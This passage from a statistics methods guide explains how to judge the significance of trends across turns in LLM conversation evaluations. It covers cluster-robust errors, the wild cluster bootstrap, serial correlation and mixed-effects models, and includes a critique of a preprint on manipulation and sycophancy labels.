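Conversations may share a user, as in *PRISM-X*, or a scenario or an opening prompt, and the cluster may then have to be larger than a single conversation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that analysts should cluster if the study sampled clusters from a larger population or assigned a treatment to whole clusters, and that correlated residuals alone are not a reason to cluster. For a trend over turns, this usually means clustering at the highest level that the study sampled and that several conversations share.

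Suppose the team's 40 conversations came from ten simulated users with four conversations each, and half of the variance in slopes was between users. The true standard error would be 0.0213, but clustering by conversation would still give about 0.0144, and a test using that value would produce a false positive about 17% of the time when there was no trend. To cluster by user, the team can average each user's four slopes and run a t test on the ten averages, which gives a p-value of about 0.27.

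Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, had to make this choice in a study of whether models protect users from rental scams. Their 300 conversations come from 20 scenario families. Each family has its own property, company and application process, and appears in 15 versions: one legitimate condition and four types of fraud, each in three styles of wording. They bootstrap by family, drawing 20 families with replacement and keeping all versions of each. They do not publish intervals for independent cases, but the simple formula for a percentage gives them. The table shows how often four of the models intervened in the 240 scam conversations:

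| Model | Conversations with an intervention | 95% interval if the 240 cases were independent | Published 95% interval, by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 18.8–29.6 | 13.3–37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 49.1–61.7 | 44.6–66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 93.8–98.7 | 92.5–99.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 43.7–56.3 | 44.6–55.4 |

For Llama the interval by family is more than twice as wide, while for GPT-4.1-mini it is slightly narrower. The likely reason is that every family contains the same types of fraud in the same proportions, so a model that reacts mainly to the type of fraud will have a similar total in every family.

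The benchmark in *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) has 354 conversations, each in ten languages. Because the ten versions are translations of the same conversation, the bootstrap draws source conversations and keeps all ten versions together. Muse-Spark 1.2, the model with the largest gap, did 31.5 points worse on speech than on transcripts, with an interval from 28 to 35. The intervals for single languages are 11 to 13 points wide. Treating the ten versions as independent would give their average an interval less than 4 points wide, about half the correct width.

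The languages are not clusters in that study, because its claim is about these ten languages, which are not a random sample from a larger set. A claim about languages in general would need a different analysis.

Simulated conversations often share a starting point. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses each task instruction to simulate ten conversations. For a claim about tasks of that kind, the cluster should be the instruction, so 1,000 conversations from 100 instructions count as 100 clusters.

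No choice of cluster helps if researchers have only one example of what they want to generalize about. In Timoneda's audit, all 50 conversations for a given assistant, topic and identity follow the same script. Clustering by conversation shows how much the results would vary if someone ran those scripts again, but not how much they would vary with another script for the same identity, such as a strongly conservative user, because there is no second script to compare.

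Sometimes two kinds of cluster overlap without one containing the other, as when every user discusses each of 20 topics. An analyst can then add the cluster-robust variance by user to the variance by topic and subtract the variance by user–topic combination, which would otherwise count twice. This works only if there are enough of both users and topics.

### When there are few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors and the conversation bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. With few clusters, both methods understate the uncertainty. The line is fitted to the same clusters, so their residuals are too small. With $k$ equal clusters, the uncorrected variance estimate averages $(k-1)/k$ of the true variance, so it is 20% too small with five clusters. The standard error also varies widely from sample to sample, but the usual threshold of 1.96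 standard errors assumes that it is known exactly.

A test with the uncorrected formula and a threshold of 1.96 is meant to give false positives 5% of the time. For conversations of equal length with normally distributed slopes, the calculated rate is 6% with 40 clusters, 7% with 20, 10% with ten and 15% with five. Bootstrap percentile intervals have much the same problem. The error is therefore small for the team with 40 conversations but large enough to matter for the team with ten simulated users.

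The standard correction multiplies the variance by $k/(k-1)$ and takes the threshold from a t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This raises the threshold to 2.02 for 40 clusters and 2.78 for five. In the balanced case, the correction brings the false-positive rate back to exactly 5%, because the result is identical to the t test on slopes. The correction can still fail if the clusters differ greatly in size, or if the information about a coefficient comes from only a few of them. For example, if three of 20 conversations ran with a different system prompt, the standard error for that prompt's effect depends mostly on those three.

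The wild cluster bootstrap was designed for such cases. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) tested it in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*. To test whether a slope is zero, the team would:

1. Fit the pooled regression and divide the slope by its cluster-robust standard error to get t.
2. Fit the regression again with the slope fixed at zero, and save the residuals.
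3. Toss a coin for each conversation. On heads, keep all its residuals, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
4. Add these residuals to the fitted values from step 2. This creates a dataset in which the true slope is zero.
5. Compute t for the new dataset as in step 1, and repeat from step 3 several thousand times.
6. Use as the p-value the share of simulated t values that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

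The residuals in a conversation either all change sign or all keep it, so the product of any two stays the same and their dependence is preserved. Every simulated dataset also includes every conversation, with its original length and system prompt, whereas an ordinary bootstrap could leave out all three conversations with the unusual prompt. Because the method compares t values rather than slopes, it also accounts for error in the estimated standard error. In the balanced example, it amounts to randomly reversing the signs of the 40 slopes, and the p-value should be close to the t test's 0.095.

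In simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, standard tests rejected true null hypotheses too often with five to 30 clusters. Where the rate was 10%, bootstrap methods of this kind could bring it down to the intended 5%. But with five clusters, the coin tosses have only 32 possible outcomes, and two of them always reproduce the size of the original t value, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. A team with five users could therefore never reach significance at the 5% level this way, however strong the trend. Drawing from six possible multipliers instead of two allows more finely spaced p-values but adds no information about other users.

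No fixed number of clusters is always enough. Cameron and Miller put the upper limit of "few" anywhere from 20 to 50 when clusters are equal in size, and higher when they are not. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for applied researchers by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), recommends checking how much each cluster influences the result. It favours the wild cluster bootstrap and the jackknife, which estimates the variance by leaving out one cluster at a time and refitting the model. The jackknife is useful even when the standard error is not in doubt, because it shows whether a trend depends on a handful of conversations, as the trend for Claude does in Harshavardhan's study.

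In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object more broadly to large-sample formulas. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. They show that intervals based on it are usually much too narrow for small benchmarks, and they recommend other frequentist methods or Bayesian ones. The relevant sample size here is 40 conversations, not 800 turns, so the dataset is small by their standard. This is less serious for slopes. Each slope is a weighted sum of 20 scores, so its distribution is often close to normal, and the t distribution allows for the small number of conversations. The objection is much stronger for pass/fail outcomes, especially when nearly all conversations pass or nearly all fail.

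Bootstrapping by cluster does not solve that problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, a fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not intervene in any of the 240 scam conversations. Every resample of the 20 scenario families therefore contains only zeros, and the published 95% interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. Yet if Qwen intervened in 14% of all such families, a sample of 20 would still include none of the families where it intervenes about 5% of the time.

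## Serial correlation and the effective number of turns

Clustering by conversation works only if there are enough conversations. An analyst with only a few long transcripts, or just one, must estimate the uncertainty from the turns themselves, based on how much information each turn adds to the earlier ones. A well-known formula does this by converting the number of turns into a smaller, effective number. It suits some questions but is very inaccurate for others. Schessl's study of conversation scores, which reports that 42% of significant findings disappear after correction, relies partly on this formula, so the formula's limits matter for judging that result.

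### The lag-1 correlation and the usual formula

The lag-1 correlation $r$ of a conversation is the correlation between each turn's score and the next turn's score. A 20-turn conversation has 19 such pairs (turns 1 and 2, turns 2 and 3, and so on). If $r$ is zero, knowing one score does not help predict the next, and if $r$ is near 1, the next score will be almost the same.

The formula assumes first-order dependence, which means that the past affects a score only through the score just before it. At a distance of $h$ turns, the correlation is then $r^h$. For the average of $n$ such scores with variance $\sigma^2$,

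$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)r^h\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The bracket adds up the correlations of all pairs at every distance $h$. In a long series, $h/n$ is tiny wherever $r^h$ still matters, and the sum becomes the fraction on the right. Dividing $n$ by that fraction gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

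With $r=0.5$, 200 turns are worth 67 independent ones, and with $r=0.8$ they are worth 22. The formula also works for the slope of a long series, but for short conversations it exaggerates the loss. This table gives the factor by which serial correlation multiplies the variance:

| Lag-1 correlation | Long series | Average over 20 turns | Slope over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
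| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 3.8 |

The factor for a slope is slightly smaller at 0.9 than at 0.8. When deviations fade that slowly, much of each one lasts the whole conversation and shifts the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect the slope.

The formula also understates the loss if correlations fade more slowly than $r^h$, because the lag-1 value then misses most of the dependence. In *Naturally Trendy*, Cohn and Lins (2005) studied trend tests for series with very long memory. When the memory was strong, the false-positive rate of a standard likelihood ratio test was far from its nominal 5%, even in very large samples.

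The formula also ignores differences between conversations. When the 40 conversations in the running example differ only in level, the scores within each conversation have no serial correlation. The formula would therefore count all 800 turns as independent, although the average is only as precise as one from 91 independent scores. When the trends differ as well, the true variance of the slope is 2.1 times the pooled one, and the formula still makes no correction.

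### Correlating two series

Many studies ask whether a score goes together with something else that varies from turn to turn, such as whether the user is pushing back. The appropriate correction then depends on the serial correlation of both series. Anděl and Antoch (1998), in *On Bartlett's Test for Correlation Between Time Series*, trace the usual approximation to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935. For lag-1 correlations $r_x$ and $r_y$ it is

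$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r_x r_y}{1+r_x r_y}$$

To correlate two series, we multiply their deviations from the mean at each turn and add up the products. If the series are unrelated, neighbouring products have a correlation of $r_x r_y$, where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are each series' correlation between neighbouring turns. This is zero when one series is independent from turn to turn, however persistent the other is. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a more general version that sums the products of the two series' correlations at every distance between turns. They also conclude that the ordinary t test with $n-2$ degrees of freedom is valid if either series is serially independent.

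Setting $r_y=1$ reduces Bartlett's formula to the one for a single series, so the simpler version applies when the second series barely changes from one turn to the next. An average in effect has a constant second series, and a trend has the turn number, which changes very little between turns compared with its range over a long conversation. A label that switches back and forth needs a smaller correction.

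Schessl illustrates the single-series formula with 200 turn pairs, a metric with a lag-1 correlation of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.15 between the metric and a yes/no label. The p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.51. With Bartlett's formula, the result depends on how persistent the label is:

| Lag-1 correlation of the label | Effective number of turn pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.034 |
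| 0.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.51 |

Anděl and Antoch checked Bartlett's formula by simulating pairs of unrelated series, 100,000 for each combination of length and lag-1 correlations. For series of 20 observations with lag-1 correlations of 0.1 and 0.2, 5% of the simulated correlations were above 0.383. This threshold rose only to 0.401 when the lag-1 correlations were 0.1 and 0.9, but to 0.636 when they were 0.8 and 0.9. Bartlett's formula gives 0.971 for the last case, so it is far too strict for short series when both have high lag-1 correlations. For series of 200 observations with the same lag-1 correlations, the thresholds were close, at 0.278 in the simulations and 0.293 from the formula.

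Another option is prewhitening, in which the analyst fits a time-series model to one series and keeps only what its past values do not predict. In theory this makes an ordinary test valid, but in Cliff and colleagues' experiments it almost always failed to control the false-positive rate. They recommend correcting the test's degrees of freedom instead.

### Running totals and rolling averages

Some conversation metrics are cumulative, such as a running total of per-turn tone scores from −1 to 1. If the tone scores are independent and average zero, the total is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus an independent step. A random walk has no tendency to return to its starting point, so it often appears to have a trend even though its steps average zero.

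Yule (1926) used the term "nonsense-correlations" for high correlations between quantities that vary over time but have no meaningful connection, even when the correlations are significant by the ordinary test. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) studied the case where one of the quantities is time itself. When they regressed trendless random walks on time, the R-squared, or share of variance that the line accounts for, was about 0.44 regardless of the length of the series. In an ordinary regression, this R-squared would correspond to a t value of 3.8 with 20 turns and 8.8 with 100, so a false trend looks more certain as the number of turns grows. The Cochrane–Orcutt method, a standard correction for serial correlation, only partly reduced the bias in their tests.

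Looking at a plot doesn't protect an analyst from being misled by serial correlation. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves artificial cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the series. In a 20-turn conversation, that is a single wave of about 17 turns, which an analyst could easily read as a rise followed by a recovery. *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence* (Bishara, Peller and Galuska, 2021) replicated a 1990 experiment in which serial dependence misled people who judged graphs by eye.

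Random walks are less of a problem when there are many conversations. The false trend goes up in some conversations and down in others, so the 40 slopes scatter around zero, and a t test on the slopes accounts for this scatter. The main risk is in drawing conclusions from a single transcript or pooling the turns.

A running total of sycophancy scores, each from 0 to 10, has a more basic problem because it can never fall. If every reply scores 3, the total rises by 3 per turn even though the model's behaviour stays the same. All 40 conversations would show the same rise, so clustering could not remove it. A significant slope would only mean that the average score is above zero.

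A rolling average of the last $W$ turns shares $W-1$ of its scores with the next average, so successive averages have a lag-1 correlation of $(W-1)/W$ even when the scores are independent. This is 0.8 for a window of five turns and 0.95 for a window of 20. Unlike a running total, a rolling average eventually returns to its usual level, but over stretches shorter than the window it drifts in much the same way. In a 20-turn conversation, a five-turn window yields 16 averages, but only four non-overlapping windows fit.

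### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the turn before. Differencing a running total recovers the individual scores, and if these are independent, no serial correlation remains. Schessl recommends differencing for this reason. In that study, it lowered the lag-1 correlation of the strongest cumulative metric from 0.93 to 0.12, although the average lag-1 correlation across all differenced totals was still 0.438.

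Differencing ordinary per-turn scores usually makes serial correlation worse. The changes from turn 7 to 8 and from turn 8 to 9 both contain the score at turn 8, with opposite signs. The differences therefore have a lag-1 correlation of −0.5 if the scores are independent, and $-(1-r)/2$ if the scores have first-order dependence.

The average of a conversation's 19 changes is its last score minus its first, divided by 19, so it is only as precise as a comparison of those two scores. If the team also treated the 760 changes as independent, it would get a standard error of 0.062 for the average change, more than three times the correct value of 0.019. The t value would be 0.4, and ignoring the dependence between changes would make the test much too cautious.

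Differencing also changes the question that a study of labels can answer. Suppose a model becomes very sycophantic at turn 5 and stays that way until turn 20. The differenced score is large at turn 5 and stays near zero for the next 15 turns. An analyst testing whether manipulation goes together with high sycophancy would find almost nothing, because the differenced score can only show a link to manipulation that coincides with a jump in sycophancy.

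### Persistence in the model and in the judge

Some serial correlation reflects real persistence in behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) models conversations as a two-state Markov chain, in which a behaviour is either present or absent at each turn, with probabilities that depend only on the state at the previous turn. The paper measures persistence by the trace of the transition matrix, which is the probability of staying in one state plus the probability of staying in the other. If a sycophantic reply is followed by another with probability 0.8, and a non-sycophantic reply is followed by another with probability 0.9, the trace is 1.7. The lag-1 correlation $r$ is the trace minus 1, or 0.7. The correlation at lag $h$ is $r^h$, so the formula for averages also applies to yes/no scores of this kind.

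Differences between conversations can produce a high trace in the transition matrix even when no reply influences the next. Suppose half the conversations have a user who provokes sycophancy in 90% of replies, the other half have one who provokes it in 10%, and replies are otherwise independent. When transitions are pooled across conversations, 82% of sycophantic replies are followed by another, and the lag-1 correlation is 0.64, entirely because the conversations have different rates of sycophancy. Computing the correlation separately for each conversation removes most of this effect, but also discards the differences in level.

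A judge that sees the earlier turns can add serial correlation to the scores. If each score put 30% of its weight on the current reply and 70% on an impression carried over from previous turns, the scores would have a lag-1 correlation of 0.7 even if the replies were independent. Schessl deliberately did nearly the same thing to a metric of how far the text's meaning moves between consecutive turns, smoothing it exponentially with a weight of 0.3 on the current turn. This raised the lag-1 correlation from 0.057 to 0.70.

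To find out how much a judge contributes to the serial correlation, the team could have it rescore the same replies one at a time, in random order, with only the user message each one answers. If the lag-1 correlation dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, most of it would have come from showing the judge the context. The isolated scores are not necessarily better, because a reply that agrees with the user can look harmless unless the judge knows that the model has already argued the opposite three times.

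A judge that sees how the conversation develops can also create a false trend. If it is biased toward finding escalation and scores late turns more harshly, the same error appears in every conversation. Correcting the standard error does not remove this bias, because the correction changes only the estimated uncertainty of the trend.

### Why short conversations hide serial correlation

Estimates of $r$ from short conversations are too low on average. The analyst has to measure each score's deviation from the conversation's own average, and these deviations must sum to zero. A run of high scores raises the average, which makes the run look less exceptional and pushes the other scores below it. A common approximation for the expected estimate from $n$ turns is

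$$E(\hat r)\approx r-\frac{1+3r}{n}$$

With $n = 20$ turns and a true serial correlation of $r = 0.5$, the expected estimate is 0.375. If the analyst also subtracts a fitted line, so that a trend isn't mistaken for serial correlation, the downward bias grows to about $(2+4r)/n$ and the expected estimate falls to 0.30. The usual formula would then multiply the variance by 1.9, but the correct factor for a slope is 2.4. The formula tends to overstate the variance in short conversations, though not by enough to offset the low estimate.

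Averaging the estimates from 40 conversations makes the result more stable but doesn't reduce the bias, because nearly all of them are too low for the same reason. The team can correct the average by solving the approximation for $r$. An average estimate of 0.375 becomes $(0.375+0.05)/(1-0.15)$, or 0.5 again. This correction works reasonably well for moderate values of $r$ but is unreliable near 1.

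Schessl's correction uses such an average, taken over 202 conversations that each have 11 to 507 turn pairs, with a median of about 36. At the median length, the estimate for a metric with a true lag-1 correlation of 0.8 would average 0.71. The formula would then divide the number of turns by 5.8 instead of 9.

### Schessl's 81 associations

Schessl's corpus contains 11,639 turn pairs from five German-speaking users who talked with ChatGPT, Deepseek, Gemini and Claude. The study computes 66 metrics for each turn pair, including distances in meaning, measures of vocabulary, running totals and rolling averages. Claude Opus 4.6 also assigned three yes/no labels, for manipulative replies, replies that covertly redefine terms, and what Schessl calls emergent co-construction. The analysis tests whether metrics correlate with labels and does not estimate slopes over turns, so the 42% does not directly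 measure how many claimed trends would survive.

Average lag-1 correlations ranged widely between types of metric:

| Type of metric | Average lag-1 correlation | Effective turn pairs out of 11,639 |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 0.928 | 435 |
| Rolling averages over 20 turns | 0.910 | 549 |
| Vocabulary and structure | 0.500 | 3,880 |
| Consistency of direction | 0.206 | 7,663 |
| Text compression | 0.105 | 9,426 |
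| Change in meaning between turns | 0.057 | 10,394 |

Schessl found 81 significant associations when treating all turn pairs as independent and using a standard adjustment for multiple testing. He then retested each one with the single-series formula and with a conversation bootstrap, and counted it as robust only if both p-values were below 0.05. By this criterion, 47 associations were robust, including 27 of 44 for the manipulation label and 20 of 37 for the other two labels combined. The 34 that failed are the 42% in the title. These figures come from the preprint's first version, of April 2026, which Schessl has since revised under a new title.

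The study also held back 50 conversations to see which findings would replicate. Of 44 associations that were robust in the other 152 conversations, 25 (57%) were significant in the held-back set after correction, in the same direction. Of 30 that had been significant only in the pooled test, nine (30%) replicated.

### Too strict and too lenient

The corrected test for these associations adjusts for the metric's serial correlation but not the label's, which amounts to assuming that labels never change. If the labels were independent coin tosses, they would have no serial correlation, so by Bartlett's formula the pooled test would keep its 5% false-positive rate even for a metric with a lag-1 correlation of 0.928. Schessl uses this example to argue that the inflation does not depend on the labels, but wrongly puts the false-positive rate at about 70%, with a pooled standard error 5.2 times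 too small. For a label with a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, the rate would be about 24%, and it would approach 70% only if the label almost never switched.

The actual labels were probably quite persistent. The judge first read each conversation in full to identify turning points and phases of escalation, then labelled turns in blocks of 30 that overlapped by five. A final step reconciled disagreements between blocks. Smoothing the strongest metric doubled its correlation with the label, from 0.08 to 0.16, which also hints at persistence. If the label had depended only on the metric's value at the same turn, smoothing would have lowered the correlation to about 0.06. So some inflation is very likely, but the formula overstates it for any label that switches during a conversation.

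The formula corrects too little when conversations differ in level. Two text-compression metrics had a significant pooled correlation with the manipulation label, but both failed the corrected tests. Their average lag-1 correlation was only 0.105, so the formula reduces their t values by just 10%, which would matter only for a borderline result. Level differences are a likely explanation. If a few conversations are both highly repetitive and full of manipulative replies, the bootstrap shows that the association depends on them, but a correlation computed within conversations does not.

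Counting all metric types weakens Schessl's claim that serial correlation is the decisive factor in whether a finding survives. The preprint reports that 14% of findings fail for "memoryless" metrics and 33% for the others, but that comparison leaves out the compression metrics and a group of derived features whose average lag-1 correlation is 0.20. When these are included, 11 of 20 associations with the manipulation label survive for metrics with a lag-1 correlation of up to 0.21, compared with 16 of 24 for metrics at 0.35 or above, so the metrics with lower serial correlation lose a larger share. All three associations based on rolling averages survive, despite a lag-1 correlation of 0.91.

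For slopes, the bias can also be deflation, although Schessl describes it as "inflation, never deflation". This happens when conversations have equal length and differ only in level. DeepSeek's refusals in Timoneda's audit are an example from real data.

Several numbers in the preprint's appendix do not fit its own method. For lag-1 correlations of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, the formula gives effective sample sizes of about 7,759, 3,880 and 2,054, but the appendix lists 3,721, 1,317 and 779. Another row in the same table with a lag-1 correlation of 0.70 lists 2,033. The metric with an effective sample size of 779 has a correlation of 0.018 with its label, which would give a p-value of about 0.62. The final p-value is the larger of two, so it should be at least 0.62, but the table lists 0.344. Neither value is significant, so the conclusion for this metric doesn't change, but the results should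 be recomputed before relying on the exact count of 47.

### What happened to the other 34

Some of the 42% of associations that failed the stricter test may be real, although the preprint calls them artifacts of dependence within conversations. An association whose true size is two correctly computed standard errors from zero misses significance at the 5% level about half the time, and requiring it to pass two tests can only make misses more frequent.

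The replication results suggest that some of the 30 pooled-only findings were real. If all of them had been spurious, about one would have replicated in the right direction by chance under a valid test, but nine did. The held-back conversations were also a difficult test, because there were only 50 of them and 9% of their turns carried the manipulation label, compared with 29% in the rest.

The gap between 57% and 30% favours the corrected tests. Its p-value would be about 0.02 if the 74 associations were independent, but many of them involve related metrics on the same turns, so that calculation repeats the mistake described in the preprint. Strong associations also tend to replicate more often than weak ones under any method. It would be fairer to compare the corrected tests with pooled tests whose threshold is strict enough to keep the same number of findings.

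The small number of users is a more serious limitation. Both parts of the corpus draw on the same five people, so a habit of one user could produce an association in the first part and replicate it in the second. The bootstrap resamples conversations, which measures how results would vary with more conversations from these users, but five users are too few for a bootstrap by user. The 47 surviving associations are better supported than the 34 that failed, but they may not hold for other users.

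Schessl's survey covers 30 papers from 2020 to 2025. Four of them address the dependence between turns, two only partially, and they do so in the design of their models, for example by letting earlier events affect the probability of later ones. None of the four corrects the significance of a pooled test. Under the survey's inclusion criteria, every paper reports a statistical test on pooled turns, but the preprint does not list the tests. The other 26 papers include the chat datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and a survey of other work, for which such tests are hardly the main point, and at least five of the 26 come from outside the six conferences named in the criteria. The survey makes it plausible that correction is rare, but we cannot tell from it how many of the 26 papers would reach a different conclusion if they corrected their tests.

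## Mixed-effects models with a level and a slope for each conversation

Clustering by conversation corrects the standard error of a slope but doesn't describe how the conversations differ. A mixed-effects model includes those differences in the regression. It has an average level and an average slope for the population, and each conversation deviates from them by a random intercept for its level and a random slope for its change per turn. Psychologists and biologists have long used such models for repeated measurements of the same person or animal, and several sycophancy studies from 2026 also use them. But many analysts leave out the random slopes, which can make the model worse than the pooled regression for inferring a trend over turns.

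### The model and its standard error

For the score at turn $t$ of conversation $c$, the model is

$$y_{ct}=(\alpha+u_c)+(\beta+v_c)\,d_t+r_{ct}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_c\\ v_c\end{pmatrix}\sim N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_u^2&\sigma_{uv}\\ \sigma_{uv}&\sigma_v^2\end{pmatrix}\right),\qquad r_{ct}\sim N(0,\sigma_r^2)$$

The first line is the equation underlying the variance of an average slope, where $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the deviations of conversation $c$ in level and slope. The new term is the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, which is negative if scores tend to rise less in conversations with high scores, as they might on a scale that stops at 10.

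The covariance also depends on which turn counts as zero. In the running example, a conversation's level halfway through is unrelated to its slope. If the team counted turn 1 as zero instead, "level" would mean the score at the start, and conversations with steeper upward slopes tend to start lower. The correlation between level and slope would then be −0.61, although the data are the same. It is therefore safer to centre the turn number before fitting the model, and not to read much into this correlation.

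In lme4, a widely used R package, the team would write `score ~ turn + (1 + turn | conversation)`. The software estimates six numbers: two averages, two variances, the covariance and the residual variance. It does not estimate the 80 individual deviations as separate parameters. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains that the goal is to generalize to the population, so the fit estimates the distribution that the deviations come from.

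It can do this because the model implies a particular covariance for any two turns $s$ and $t$ of a conversation:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{cs},y_{ct})=\sigma_u^2+\sigma_{uv}(d_s+d_t)+\sigma_v^2\,d_s d_t$$

With the example's variances, this is 1.52 for turns 1 and 2, 1.00 for turns 10 and 11, and 0.42 for turns 1 and 20. If conversations differed only in level, it would be 1.00 for every pair. Maximum likelihood chooses the six values that make the observed scores most probable. The usual variant, restricted maximum likelihood, also accounts for the averages being estimated from the same data.

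The standard error of the average slope is then calculated by putting the estimated variances into the formula for the variance of an average slope. For the 40 conversations it is about 0.0146. When conversations have equal length and the estimated variances are not at their lower limit, the test of the average slope is identical to a t test on the 40 separate slopes, with 39 degrees of freedom. In less regular data, there is no exact number of degrees of freedom, so analysts use the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger approximation. lme4 itself does not print p-values for linear models.

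### Random intercepts alone

If the team writes `(1 | conversation)` instead, conversations can differ in level but share one slope. Any real differences in slope then become part of the residual scatter. The estimated residual variance rises from 1.44 to 1.66, and the standard error of the slope is the square root of 1.66/26,600, or 0.0079. The slope of 0.025 is then 3.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.012 in the pooled regression and 0.095 with random slopes on the same data.

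The pooled regression does slightly better here only because its two errors partly cancel. Random intercepts remove the one that makes the standard error too large and leave the other. If there were no average trend, these tests would find one at the nominal 5% level with the following frequencies:

| Turns per conversation | Pooled regression | Random intercepts only | Random intercepts and slopes |
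|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 29% | 5% |
| 40 | 55% | 62% | 5% |
| 80 | 77% | 79% | 5% |

The team can't assume in advance that conversations differ only in level. If that were true, random intercepts would be enough and the standard error of 0.0074 would be correct.

Biologists ran into the same problem. In *Conclusions beyond support* (2008), Schielzeth and Forstmeier describe a widespread belief that random intercepts deal with every kind of pseudoreplication, the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one animal as independent evidence. They show that random intercepts fail when a predictor varies within individuals and individuals respond differently to it. Turn number varies within a conversation, so random intercepts also fail for a trend over turns when that trend differs between conversations.

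Barr and colleagues simulated psycholinguistic experiments in which the same people, and in some designs the same test items, appeared under two conditions. They call the false-positive rates of intercept-only models in such designs potentially "catastrophically high", however one computes the p-values. They also imagine a journal editor receiving a paper on cats' food preferences that reports a p-value below 0.0001 from "a mixed effects model with random effects for cats and recipes". The editor can't judge the result because he or she can't tell from this description whether the model let preferences vary from cat to cat. Similarly, if a paper about drift mentions only "random effects for conversations", readers can't tell whether the model let the slope vary between conversations.

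### How many random effects to fit

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model for testing hypotheses chosen in advance. This model includes every random effect that the design allows, even those without clear evidence in the data. For an experimental treatment, they recommend a random slope whenever there is more than one observation per person and treatment level. Turn number needs a slightly different rule, since a conversation has only one score at each turn. Because turn number is a quantity rather than a set of categories, three scored turns are enough to separate slopes from residuals, while two are too few because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

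They object to using the data to decide whether to keep random slopes, mainly because small studies often can't detect slope differences that exist. Suppose the team had only ten conversations and the true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.04. An F test for differences between slopes, at the 5% level, would detect them about 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the team would drop the random slopes and use a test with a false-positive rate of about 13%. The overall false-positive rate would be 9% instead of 5%.

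Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, accept that random intercepts alone can produce too many false positives, but they argue that the maximal model can lose a lot of power. They recommend choosing the random effects with a model selection criterion. Some of them have also argued that when a maximal model fails to converge, meaning that the software can't settle on a solution, the usual cause is too little data for such a complex model rather than a poor algorithm.

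Barr and colleagues found only a small loss of power in their simulations, even when the random slopes they fitted did not exist in the population. The loss depends on the number of conversations. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a trend when all conversations share one slope and the analyst knows they do, a t test on separate slopes has a 78% chance of detecting the same trend with 40 conversations, 70% with ten and 56% with five. The loss is therefore trivial in the running example but serious in a very small study.

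A lenient criterion for keeping random slopes avoids much of the increase in false positives that comes from dropping them. If the team with ten conversations dropped random slopes only when the F test gave a p-value above 0.25, its overall false-positive rate would be about 6%. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that using the data to choose the model can work reasonably well with cautious criteria. They worry more that no agreed criteria exist, so researchers can pick whichever suits their result.

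The dispute matters most for models with many random effects. A grouping factor with $n$ random effects has $n(n+1)/2$ variances and covariances to estimate. A level and a slope require three, but ten effects require 55, and few datasets can support that many. When the claim is about a trend over turns, the random slope for turn number should be the last random effect to remove. Including it does little harm with a few dozen conversations, and leaving it out can raise the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 29%.

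### Singular fits

A fit is singular when an estimated variance is zero or a correlation is exactly 1 or −1. This usually means the data contain too little information about that part of the model. The software estimates the slope variance roughly as the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part expected from fitting noise. If the difference is negative, it sets the estimate to zero.

This happens easily in short conversations. With 40 conversations of five turns, noise alone would give slopes fitted separately to each conversation a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.08 for the true slopes. Even without the covariance, the model would estimate the slope variance as zero about 45% of the time. The error would do little harm here, because most of the standard error comes from noise. Leaving out the random slopes would raise the false-positive rate only from 5% to 5.4%.

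Having few conversations is a bigger concern. With ten conversations of 20 turns and a true slope standard deviation of 0.04, the estimated standard deviation would be zero about 18% of the time, and the standard error of the average slope would then be clearly too small. So an estimate of zero (a singular fit) does not show that all conversations have the same trend.

Researchers usually respond by simplifying the model in steps. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea*, a study of reading, first removed correlations, then random slopes for interactions, then the slopes with the smallest variances. Removing the correlation between level and slope is a sensible first step for a trend too, if the team has centred the turn number. Centring matters because, as Barr and colleagues note, models without this correlation are sensitive to how the analyst codes the predictor. If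 the estimated slope variance is zero, the team can check the result with a t test on the separate slopes, which doesn't depend on that estimate.

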